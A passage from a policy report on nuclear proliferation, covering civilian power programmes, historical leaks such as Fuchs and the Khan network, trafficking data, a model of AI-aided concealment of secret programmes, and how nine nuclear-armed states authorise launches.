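More accurate dates would still not show what caused what, because governments choose whether to build reactors. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes the same problem in research on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some governments joined the treaty because they did not want a bomb anyway, while others joined reluctantly and then found that it held them back. Membership alone does not distinguish the two groups. In 2016 Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this by comparing members with non-members that were similar in other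 respects. They estimated the yearly chance of pursuing weapons at 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members. This is strong evidence that the treaty restrains its members, but researchers can't match states on intentions that their leaders hide.

The same uncertainty applies to reactors. A state might build them because it feels secure and only wants electricity, which would make nuclear power look less likely to lead to weapons than it is, or partly to keep a weapons option open, which would have the opposite effect.

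Most states with reactors never tried to build a bomb, so nuclear power does not usually lead to weapons, but the evidence does not rule out a moderate effect. Even at the higher rate in Miller's data, 0.51 per cent a year, a state with a nuclear energy programme would have only about a 10 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme over 20 years, compared with 4 per cent for a state without one. That would still be a serious increase if dozens of countries built their first reactors.

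### How a power programme might hold a government back

Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that political restraints roughly cancel this advantage. One restraint is a higher risk of detection. A state with an energy programme buys from foreign companies, builds large, visible plants and usually accepts IAEA inspectors, which gives foreign intelligence agencies more to watch.

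To test this, Miller used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. The assessments underestimated progress 14.8 per cent of the time for countries with a nuclear energy programme and 51.5 per cent of the time for countries without one. They overestimated progress 48.1 per cent of the time for countries with a programme and 15.2 per cent of the time for the others. American agencies were apparently more suspicious of states with reactors, but their assessments of those states were not much more accurate. Suspicion may still be enough to bring pressure on a government. Between 1945 and 2000, the United States had sanctions in place in 29 per cent of the country-years in which a state with an energy programme was pursuing weapons, and in 8.9 per cent of those in which a state without one was.

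A government can also avoid this attention by working in secret. Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed in the 1980s. American analysts were looking for the wrong kind of programme because they had judged in 1983 that an Iraqi bomb would depend on getting a large reactor from a foreign supplier.

The other restraint is that a state with nuclear power has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had operating nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel for light-water reactors, and companies from five countries built most of the world's reactors. A supplier could therefore threaten a customer's electricity supply.

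Taiwan is the clearest example of nuclear power giving other states leverage against a weapons programme. It began a weapons programme and then a power programme, which it hoped would reduce its dependence on imported oil. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about their nuclear work, most said that Taiwan had to accept, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar threats from the United States and Canada. Taiwan and South Korea both ended their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

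Sweden had planned from the start to use its power programme to produce plutonium for weapons. But its reactors used American heavy water, and its engineers later found that light-water reactors running on American enriched fuel were more economical. Using the American heavy water or fuel for weapons would have put the whole power programme at risk.

Miller concedes these are easy cases, since all three governments were friendly to the United States, and Taiwan and South Korea also depended on it for their defence. The United States might have stopped them without threatening their reactors. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan acquired weapons while they had energy programmes. The United States never threatened France with sanctions, and waived those against India and Pakistan when other interests seemed more important. South Africa's leaders thought apartheid would keep sanctions in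 place even if the country stopped its weapons work.

The restraints therefore depend on what other governments do, not on the reactors themselves, and they may be weakening. By 2017, American companies had won export orders for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide, and Russia had become the leading exporter. Miller's 2024 study plays down the loss of American reactor sales because Washington has other means of pressure. Its greater concern is that American sanctions in general are becoming less effective and that other governments trust American promises less.

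### India's bomb and other countries' power stations

India's 1974 nuclear test is the standard example of a civilian programme producing a bomb. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a Canadian research reactor that used heavy water from the United States. According to Green, India had ostensibly separated the plutonium for a future type of power reactor. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

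Canada agreed to supply the reactor in 1956, a year before the IAEA existed. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked. India also had its own reprocessing plant.

India's case fits Fuhrmann's argument better than Miller's, although Miller counts India among the states whose energy programmes came first. India was building power reactors by the mid-1960s, and the power programme gave it a reason to build fuel plants that later produced material for weapons. But the reactor that made the plutonium for the test generated no electricity, so by itself it would not have counted as an energy programme in Miller's data. A study of power stations alone can therefore miss the part of a civilian programme that contributes most to building weapons.

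Canada's engineers had the knowledge to supply India with CIRUS, yet Canada has never pursued its own bomb. Japan could build one fairly quickly and has three nuclear-armed neighbours, but it has no nuclear weapons either. Its leaders' reasons include American protection, public hostility to nuclear weapons, and opposition from the nuclear industry. After North Korea's 2006 test, Japanese industry officials opposed even discussing a bomb because it might harm their reprocessing plans.

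India had only a few reactors when it tested its bomb, while Canada and Japan went on to build many and never built weapons. The number of power stations is therefore a poor guide to which of these countries would build a bomb. India's leaders wanted the option of building one, had plutonium that no outsider was inspecting, and expected the country to withstand other countries' response.

### The US-Saudi agreement of 2026

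Saudi Arabia has no power reactors, but it may soon begin building them with American help. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement on civil nuclear cooperation and a separate bilateral safeguards agreement (World Nuclear News, *Saudi Arabia, USA sign nuclear agreements*, 2026).

The most disputed part of the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement concerns enrichment. *US, Saudi sign civil nuclear power deal* (Straits Times, 2026) reported that the agreement allows the kingdom to enrich uranium as well as build reactors. *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* (de Guzman, 2026) said more cautiously that the deal could pave the way for enrichment and that few details were public. Several Democratic members of Congress warned of an arms race in the Middle East. As of early December, the agreement was due to take effect later that month, though the next Congress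 could still make it difficult to carry out (Arab Gulf States Institute, *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates accepted stricter terms from the United States, promising not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. Supporters of this condition call it the "gold standard". In a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Miller argued against insisting on it because a buyer who disliked the terms could go to Russia, and the United States would lose both the sale and its influence. In Miller's view, the United States could instead use diplomacy and the threat of sanctions to prevent enrichment after cooperation begins.

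Saudi Arabia will be a hard test of that advice. It would be receiving civilian help while facing a serious threat from Iran, the combination that Fuhrmann found most dangerous. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. The kingdom also has abundant oil and gas, so losing its reactor fuel would hurt it much less than it would have hurt Taiwan in 1977. Miller adds in a 2024 study that the great powers might hesitate to pressure Saudi Arabia because they are competing for its support.

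Any result will take years to appear and may be hard to interpret. If Saudi Arabia builds an enrichment plant and then starts a weapons programme, that would be evidence about the effects of enrichment and fear of Iran, but rather weak evidence about the effects of nuclear power stations.

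## How weapons capability has leaked from the states that hold it

The United States was the only nuclear-armed state for four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Most of the states that followed had some foreign help, much of it outside civilian cooperation agreements. Spies copied designs, friendly governments supplied whole plants, and a private network sold centrifuges. After 1991, many officials feared that weapons or fissile material would disappear from the former Soviet Union.

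### Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British atomic bomb project in 1941, then the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs. From August 1944 he worked at its design laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico. Over about seven years he gave Soviet intelligence almost everything he knew, including a sketch of the American plutonium bomb.

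Britain cleared Fuchs for secret work despite concerns in MI5, its domestic security service (Kassimeris and Price, *'What did you do to them Klaus?'*, 2023). MI5 watched him for several months in 1947 but found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. Codebreakers identified him only in 1949, from Soviet wartime messages. Security staff at Los Alamos listened to telephone calls and read letters but caught no spies, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein (*Why spy?*, 2015). At least four spies worked there, and historians identified the fourth, a technician, only in 2019 (Carr, *Oscar Seborer*, 2020).

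By most estimates, Fuchs saved the Soviet Union between six months and two years. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who worked on the bomb, said the spies had saved one or two years at most (Salon's *The spy who changed everything*, 2017). Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of the historian David Holloway's research, says the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence. In 1946, the CIA forecast that a Soviet bomb might come between 1950 and 1953 (History Today's *Catching Fuchs*).

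Others give espionage more credit. A book review published by the CIA calls the 1949 test the direct result of Soviet infiltration of the Manhattan Project. Carr calls Fuchs's contribution decisive, and quotes the Soviet weapons designer Yuli Khariton as saying that the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs. His contribution could have been decisive and still have saved only a year or two, if it determined when the Soviets got the bomb rather than whether they got it. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure the time saved, because Soviet scientists did not entirely trust the stolen information and redid the work themselves.

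The information was useful only to a country that had good physicists and was willing to spend enormous sums. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trick. Stalin made the bomb his first priority only after Hiroshima. By 1951 the Soviet project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them looking for or mining uranium, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

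In August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough uranium. A Soviet team had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, reckoned that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. This lucky find of raw material may therefore have saved about as much time as Fuchs did.

### Soviet help for China and French help for Israel

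In October 1957 the Soviet Union secretly promised China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to make more. Soviet engineers helped design a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a plutonium complex in Gansu province, and trained Chinese specialists. As relations worsened, Moscow told Beijing in June 1959 that it would not send the sample bomb, and in 1960 it withdrew its experts, some of whom took their blueprints with them. Chinese engineers finished the Lanzhou plant, and in October 1964 China tested a bomb made with uranium enriched there.

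France's help to Israel was more complete. Under agreements made in 1957, French companies built a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, and an underground plant to separate plutonium from its fuel. France had not yet tested a bomb of its own. Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in 1958, tried to end the cooperation, but his government let the French firms finish most of their contracts. Historians generally think that Israel had assembled its first crude weapons by the war of June 1967.

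In *Exporting the Bomb*, Matthew Kroenig looked for a pattern in these and other cases of sensitive nuclear assistance. He argues that a state is less likely to give such help if it can send forces into the recipient's territory, because the recipient's bomb would take that freedom away. It is more likely to help, he argues, if the two states share an enemy, since the bomb would mainly constrain that enemy. He also finds that states are more willing to help if they do not depend on a superpower, which would probably object.

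France and Israel fit this account well. France was unlikely to fight Israel, and both governments saw Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, as an enemy. The Soviet Union and China are a harder case. They shared an enemy in the United States, but the Soviet Union was also China's much stronger neighbour and had good reason to fear a Chinese bomb, which may help explain why it stopped its assistance halfway.

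Kroenig argues that sensitive assistance makes a bomb more likely partly because recipients can skip design stages and learn from people who have already done the work. As with civilian agreements, though, a government that gets help may already have decided to build a bomb. Several recipients on Kroenig's list, including Brazil, Iraq, Libya and Taiwan, never built one. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery has argued that foreign help often did little for badly run programmes and may even have slowed some of them.

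### The Khan network

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan got his knowledge of centrifuges from Urenco, a civilian company that enriched uranium for power stations. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set it up around 1970. In 1972, Khan took a job with a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. He visited the enrichment plant at Almelo and translated secret German centrifuge documents.

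After India's 1974 test, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and offered to help. Dutch officials became suspicious of Khan and moved him to less sensitive work. At the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan with copies of the designs and a list of Urenco's suppliers. Ruud Lubbers, a Dutch minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so that the agency could keep watching him.

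Pakistani buyers then went to European firms for parts. Many of these purchases were legal, because export controls at the time covered few individual components. By the mid-1980s Pakistan could enrich uranium to weapons grade. It also had help from China, which reportedly supplied a tested bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons.

Khan later used the buying network to sell centrifuge technology. Iran bought centrifuge drawings and parts starting in 1987, and its first standard centrifuge was based on the design Khan had taken from the Netherlands. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges, probably in the late 1990s. Libya, the most ambitious customer, began buying in 1997, later ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges, and received documents for a bomb design. Workshops in Malaysia, Turkey and other countries made the parts, and Dubai was the main shipping point.

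American and British intelligence had watched the network for several years and had recruited at least one source inside it. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities, acting on American and British information, diverted a ship called the *BBC China* to an Italian port. It was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. Libya was already negotiating with London and Washington, and in December it renounced its weapons programme and handed over its equipment and records. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

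Pakistan's government said that Khan had acted without its authority, but Kroenig counts the sales as Pakistani state assistance. North Korea was supplying Pakistan with missile technology in the same period, which makes it hard to believe that no senior official knew. Whether the state was involved matters for policy because police and customs officers can break up a smuggling ring but have much less power over a government that protects one.

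The Khan case is strong evidence that civilian nuclear technology and weapons are linked. Pakistan got the central technology for its bomb from a company that made fuel for power stations, and two of the company's three national partners had no nuclear weapons. But the leak came from one of the few kinds of plant that bring a state close to a bomb. An employee of an ordinary power station or a hospital would have had nothing comparable to take.

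### Weapons and material after the Soviet collapse

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left about 1,900 long-range warheads in Ukraine, 1,400 in Kazakhstan and 81 in Belarus, as well as many shorter-range weapons. Ukraine's share was larger than the arsenals of Britain, France and China combined. Russia kept the codes needed to launch the missiles, so the three new governments could not use the weapons on their soil. Ukrainian engineers might have been able to bypass the controls, though analysts disagree on how long that would have taken.

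All three countries sent the warheads to Russia, the last of them in November 1996. In return they received money, and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that their borders would be respected. Ukraine also received reactor fuel. Russia broke its assurances to Ukraine when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

Fissile material was harder to keep track of than warheads. Russia had hundreds of tonnes of it at dozens of sites, some with broken fences, unpaid guards and incomplete inventories. The United States responded with cooperative threat reduction, a programme that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar created in 1991. It paid for former Soviet states to dismantle missiles and secure their storage sites, and related programmes gave weapons scientists civilian work. In 1994, American teams secretly flew about 600 kilograms of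 highly enriched uranium out of a poorly guarded factory in Kazakhstan.

The civilian industry also helped remove weapons material. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly 20,000 warheads, and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. That fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity for much of the next two decades.

According to a *New York Times* report listed in the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026* (2026), the Trump administration is considering a plan to give companies plutonium from dismantled American warheads to make into fuel. The government has never made weapons-grade plutonium available to private companies. Once used, the fuel would be much harder to turn into a weapon, but until then more people would be handling material that a thief could use to make one.

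### How much weapons-usable material goes missing

The IAEA keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. States reported 4,626 of them between 1993 and 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Of these, 359, or about 8 per cent, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. The intent was unclear in another 1,120, and the remaining 3,147 were probably innocent, as when a forgotten radiation source turns up in scrap metal (Nuclear Engineering International).

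About 14 per cent of all the incidents involved nuclear material, but that category includes natural and low-enriched uranium, and far fewer involved weapons-usable material. The IAEA (2019) broke down the 3,497 incidents recorded up to 2018. Its categories add up to 33 cases of highly enriched uranium and four of plutonium, about 1 per cent of the total, excluding small plutonium sources such as those in smoke detectors. Such cases made up 14 of the 285 incidents linked to trafficking or malicious use, or about 5 per cent.

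Most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material involved grams. A few involved kilograms, the last in 1994. The small quantities offer only limited reassurance, because the data come from seizures and voluntary reports and nobody knows how many sales succeeded. The IAEA noted that some of the seized material appeared to be samples from larger stocks.

Recent reports show no surge in trafficking. Only three of the 147 incidents reported in 2024 were likely to involve trafficking or malicious use, according to the IAEA (2025). The total rose to 236 in 2025, but this was because states reported older incidents late, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Nearly 70 per cent of the thefts reported in the past decade happened during authorised transport. Most of the stolen or lost material came from industrial and medical equipment, so civilian use creates a large and persistent security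 problem, but the main risks are contamination and injury.

### Why leaks produced few new nuclear-armed states

Spying, foreign aid or smuggling helped the Soviet Union, China, Israel and Pakistan build bombs sooner, so leaks contributed to at least four of today's nine arsenals. No government is known to have gained a lasting arsenal just by stealing or buying finished weapons. These four still had to make fissile material, which Wellerstein describes as most of the work of building a bomb. The Soviet Union could not use Fuchs's sketch without plutonium, whereas a thief who copies an AI model needs only enough computers to run it.

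Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and cannot fully write it down. A customer can do little without it. Libya, for example, had bought centrifuges, parts and bomb documents, but when inspectors arrived, much of the equipment was still in boxes and Libya had not enriched any uranium. Pakistan, by contrast, had Khan himself, other trained engineers and a government that supported them for years.

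Secrecy therefore mainly delayed the spread of the bomb. Wellerstein notes that well-informed American generals, such as Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, never expected to keep the bomb from other countries permanently. They wanted to make it slower and more expensive to build. A delay of a few years gives other governments time to apply pressure and the state seeking the bomb time to change its mind.

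Large plants are also difficult to hide. Enrichment and reprocessing can release detectable traces, and both usually need large buildings and unusual imports. Since 1991 governments and inspectors have uncovered major secret work in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. They may have missed other work, and some of their discoveries came late. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall of centrifuges at its main nuclear site that outsiders had not known about.

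### Whether AI makes a secret programme easier to hide

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) ask whether new technology could end detection's advantage. AI models might replace some of the experienced specialists that a weapons programme needs, and 3D printing might replace some of the imports that give it away. AI can also aid detection by searching satellite images and trade records for signs of a secret plant. But they argue that commercial competition continuously improves the tools that could help a weapons programme, while governments tend to improve detection only after a crisis.

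Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of this race between concealment and detection, which they score at 20 and 50 today. The gap between the scores determines the chance that a secret programme escapes notice. The model assumes 0.05 secret attempts a year worldwide, equivalent to ten technically advanced states each having a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of starting one. The detection score rises modestly in years three and seven, while the concealment score rises quickly at first and then levels off at 120.

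If AI progress is limited, concealment overtakes detection after about 6.3 years. Almost every attempt after that has a 90 per cent chance of going undetected, because the model sets the minimum chance of detection at 10 per cent. Each year then adds about 0.045 undetected attempts (0.05 × 0.9). By the end of the decade the expected number is 0.17, giving a 16 per cent chance of at least one. With faster AI progress, concealment overtakes detection after about four years in the middle scenario and about one year in the fastest.

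The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years. The last two columns assume that more states try once concealment is far ahead of detection, raising the rate of attempts to as much as four times the original.

| AI progress | Concealment doubles about every | Fixed rate of attempts | More states try | More states try, but governments invest heavily in detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
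| Limited | 3 years | 16% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive | 2 years | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 7 months | 33% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection nearly removes the risk if AI advances slowly but leaves most of it if AI advances very fast. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the fastest case governments would do better to restrict the enabling technology, including access to some AI models, and to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. The slowest case assumes models stop improving at about the level of a capable graduate student. The best models have since passed that level in several fields, so the other two cases are more relevant now.

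Allison and Herzog offer the model to organise the problem, not to forecast, and its results depend largely on its assumptions. Concealment can rise to 120, while detection never scores above 82 in any scenario, so concealment eventually overtakes detection in all of them and only the timing differs. The starting scores also imply that a secret programme would almost certainly be found today, which is too optimistic given how long Iraq and North Korea hid theirs.

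The largest uncertainty is how far AI can reduce the need for visible plants. It could plausibly help a government design a weapon, but that work was always easy to hide in a small laboratory. Enriching uranium still takes machines, electricity and time, and Allison and Herzog accept that physical limits would constrain even a programme with superhuman design tools. For AI to have as large an effect as their fastest scenario suggests, it would have to help states make centrifuges without suspicious imports and run them undetected.

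*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 32 specialists in nuclear security and technology, who were also divided between worry and hope. The interviews cast doubt on the long-held assumption that outsiders can find secret weapons programmes, but pointed to better ways of verifying arms control. Commercial technology already helps with detection. In 2026, commercially available satellite images alerted the IAEA to activity at Iran's Isfahan tunnels.

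## Who can order a nuclear launch

In most of the nine nuclear-armed states, a single leader has launch authority, the power to give a valid order to use the weapons, but cannot fire them alone. In *The Finger on the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) compare all nine states and distinguish the authority to order a launch from the ability to carry one out. That ability usually belongs to officers much further down the chain of command. A control system has to stop those officers from acting without an order and ensure that they act on a valid one.

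### From warning to launch in the United States

The American procedure is the best documented. Planners developed it during the Cold War to answer a surprise Soviet missile attack, and its time limits are still based on that scenario. Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast might take half as long, according to the Congressional Research Service.

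*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes what would happen in that time, based partly on interviews with General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, and Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once and alert command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. Staff there would judge how likely the attack was to be real. If it looked like a massive surprise attack, they would probably contact the president immediately, minutes after launch. Ground radars could not confirm the warning until about ten minutes after launch, so the president might have to decide whether to wait for them.

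The president would join an emergency conference over a secure line with whichever advisers were available. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, would probably explain the options in the "black book", a short menu of prepared attack plans. A military aide who is always near the president carries it in a briefcase. The president could also ask for a new plan, though in a crisis planners would only have time to prepare a small one. Another option would be to wait and see whether any warheads landed. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the briefing and decide.

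To give the order, the president would read a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit", to the Pentagon's command centre. The code proves who is speaking but does not unlock any weapon. The command centre would then send the forces an encrypted message of about 150 characters containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. This could take as little as a minute.

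Launch crews would check the message against a sealed card from their safe. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and only two crews have to turn their keys, so the launch would go ahead even if the other six officers refused. The missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the order arrived. A submarine would need about 15 minutes to fire, and four of its crew would have to take part. Nobody can recall a missile or disarm it in flight.

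The president's deadline for ordering a launch depends on what the attack would destroy, mainly the missile silos and the command system. If the first warheads were due in 15 minutes, the warning might take three or four minutes and sending and carrying out the order another three, leaving the president eight or nine minutes to decide. Submarines at sea would probably survive, so the president could use their missiles later.

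### Who may advise and who may refuse

The secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command may advise the president, but neither they nor Congress can veto a launch order. Former officials disagree about whether the order would pass through the secretary of defense. A former senior Pentagon official testified in 2017 that it would, while William Perry, a former secretary, says it can go straight to the commanders. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command.

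The one legal check is that officers must refuse an unlawful order. Under the law of armed conflict, an attack must be necessary and proportionate and must distinguish between military targets and civilians. But only the head of Strategic Command and the senior officers at the command centre would know enough to judge whether an order met these requirements. A crew in an underground bunker would receive a valid code without an explanation. The Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would more often lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

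The political scientist Peter Feaver separates cases in which the military wakes the president from cases in which the president wakes the military. If no missiles are on their way, officers have time to ask questions and bring in other officials. Kehler and Weaver both think this would almost certainly stop a president who suddenly decided to start a nuclear war. Weaver is more worried about an erratic president during a conventional war, when officers would already be carrying out orders to use force and it would be easier to make a legal case for a nuclear strike.

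Officials have sometimes tried to add a check. In 1974 the secretary of defense, James Schlesinger, was alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour and told officers to consult him or the secretary of state before acting on a nuclear order. In the last days of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked officers to call him if they received one. The officers had no obligation to comply with these requests, and Schlesinger and Milley might have had no lawful way to stop an order even if they had been consulted.

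### The other eight states

The table relies mainly on Lewis and Tertrais, so some details may have changed since 2019. The entry for North Korea includes the country's 2022 law.

| State | Who decides | Who must concur | Delegation and succession | How sure the sources are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | President | Unclear: the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff help prepare the order | Prime minister succeeds; Perimeter system as a last resort | Official doctrine names the president; details come from accounts over 20 years old |
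| United Kingdom | Prime minister | Nobody, though two officials authenticate the order | Up to three secret deputies; letters of last resort | Good, with some dispute about the role of the military chief |
| France | President | Nobody formally; a senior general reportedly confirms the order with his own code | President of the Senate succeeds; emergency arrangements are secret | Good on authority, weaker on the codes |
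| China | Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission | Officially the commission commands; probably nobody else has to agree | None known | Moderate |
| India | Prime minister, as chair of the command authority's Political Council | Possibly the national security adviser, as authenticator | An alternate command authority takes over | Official doctrine names the prime minister; the rest is mostly inference |
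| Pakistan | Committee of ministers and military chiefs, chaired by the prime minister | Consensus or, failing that, a majority | A 2010 law allows delegation to senior officers | The law is public; the army's real influence is not |
| Israel | Prime minister | At least one other person, probably the defence minister | Unknown | Weak, because Israel does not confirm that it has the weapons |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | Nobody, as far as outsiders know | Automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system | The law is public; the practice is almost unknown |

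Russia's president, its defence minister and probably its chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase called a Cheget, which connects them to a special communications network. The General Staff holds the launch codes. Perimeter is a backup in case an attack kills the leadership. It works only if someone has switched it on, nuclear explosions have occurred on Russian territory and all contact with the political and military leaders has been lost. Officers on duty can then launch rockets that broadcast the order to the surviving forces. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic "dead hand" in the 1980s but never put it into service, although popular accounts often describe Perimeter as one.

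In Britain, each new prime minister writes four letters of last resort, one for the commander of each missile submarine, to be opened if the government has been destroyed. Past options have included retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the choice to the commander, and placing the submarine under an ally's command. Only the prime minister and anyone they confide in know which option a letter contains.

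According to Chinese defence papers, the Central Military Commission, which had seven members in 2019, directly commands the nuclear forces. Xi was the only civilian member, and Lewis and Tertrais thought the decision to launch would probably be his alone. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says more definitely that China's rules give operational authority only to the commission's chairman.

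Pakistan is the furthest from one-person control, at least on paper, because a committee decides whether to launch. In 2019 the committee had five civilian members and four military chiefs, and the general who ran the nuclear staff also took part. Lewis and Tertrais suspect that the military would make the decision in practice but would want civilians to share the responsibility. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 strengthened the army's position by putting its chief in charge of all the armed forces.

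North Korea's law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces. If an attack endangers the command system, the law requires an immediate and automatic strike under a plan made in advance. This could mean that a machine launches the strike, but standing orders to a few trusted officers would also fit the wording. Under such orders, people other than Kim could start a nuclear war.

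### Weapons that must always work and never work

Feaver calls the central difficulty the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons should always work when the right person orders their use, because otherwise an enemy might hope to escape retaliation, but they should never work at any other time. Most measures that help with one aim make the other harder to achieve.

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a warhead without the right code. It protects against thieves and against officers acting on their own. The United States, Russia, France and Pakistan are known to have such controls. The British government said in 2007 that its submarines did not need them, because so many of the crew must act together to launch a missile.

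Two-person rules require at least two people to take part in a step such as turning keys or entering codes. Some states also divide the work between organisations. In France, a separate chain that includes a unit of the gendarmerie, a military police force, checks that the forces are carrying out the president's actual order. China reportedly sends separate orders to the units with the missiles and those with the warheads.

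China stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles. This is a stronger safeguard, since nobody can launch a nuclear missile until people have moved and fitted the warhead, but an enemy might destroy the warheads first. A submarine has to go on patrol with its warheads already fitted, so China is giving up some of this protection as it sends more missiles to sea. Analysts disagree on how it will control them.

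On the "always" side, the United States keeps an airborne command post ready to take off within minutes, and another type of aircraft can launch the land-based missiles if their control centres are destroyed. High alert allows missiles to be fired before an attack reaches them, but it leaves less time to discover that a warning is false, as several have been.

In the United States, the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began as a safeguard against unauthorized use. President Harry Truman had little part in the order to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Leslie Groves of the Manhattan Project described Truman's role as "one of noninterference". On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, the army told Groves not to drop another bomb on Japan without the president's express authority. In 1948 Truman told his defense secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel"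 deciding when to use an atomic bomb. The bombs had no locks then, so anyone who had one could set it off. That September the National Security Council made the president's authority formal policy.

Soviet bombers and missiles later gave presidents a different reason to keep this power, because one person can decide faster than a committee. The rule stayed much the same, but its main justification changed from preventing the use of nuclear weapons to enabling their use within minutes.

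### Delegated authority in the Cold War

The president was not always the only American who could authorise a nuclear strike. In the 1950s the United States had poor warning systems and no reliable way to send orders quickly, and President Dwight Eisenhower feared that an attack would destroy American forces before he could respond. In April 1956 he gave air defence units advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain senior commanders order nuclear strikes after a major attack if they could not reach him or had no time to try.

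Eisenhower had hesitated over how much authority to delegate. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy still left Eisenhower's instructions in place.

From 1957 to 1968, standing orders code-named Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if China had nothing to do with the attack. In October 1968, all the advisers who met President Lyndon Johnson to discuss the orders recommended changing them. Johnson's revisions included a rule that commanders should answer a conventional attack only with conventional forces.

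The last known delegation of American authority to use nuclear weapons ended in 1992. Until then, the head of North American air defence could use low-yield nuclear weapons over the United States and Canada under strict conditions, after repeated attempts to contact civilian leaders. American submarine crews had no such authority, but until 1997 they could physically launch their missiles without a code from outside the submarine. During the Cold War, Britain also delegated authority to the Royal Air Force's Strike Command in case a nuclear attack left no political leader able to give orders.

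In 1960, more than one American had the authority to launch nuclear weapons, although official statements implied that only the president did. Historians published the first documentary evidence of this delegation only in 1998, and many of the details are still secret. The number of people who can launch nuclear weapons today may also be higher than official statements suggest, particularly in states that publish less than the United States does. It would still be tiny compared with the number who work with civilian nuclear technology.

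Kehler says the United States abandoned delegation because its risks came to outweigh its benefits. That choice became easier once satellites could detect an attack and secure networks could carry an order within minutes, because a president then had less need to delegate authority in advance.

### The debate over sole authority

Trump's first term revived doubts about giving one person the power to order a nuclear launch, though Wellerstein (2020) notes that politicians have often used the question for political advantage. In a 2023 poll, 61 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with sole authority. Members of Congress have introduced several bills to limit it since Trump returned to office in 2025.

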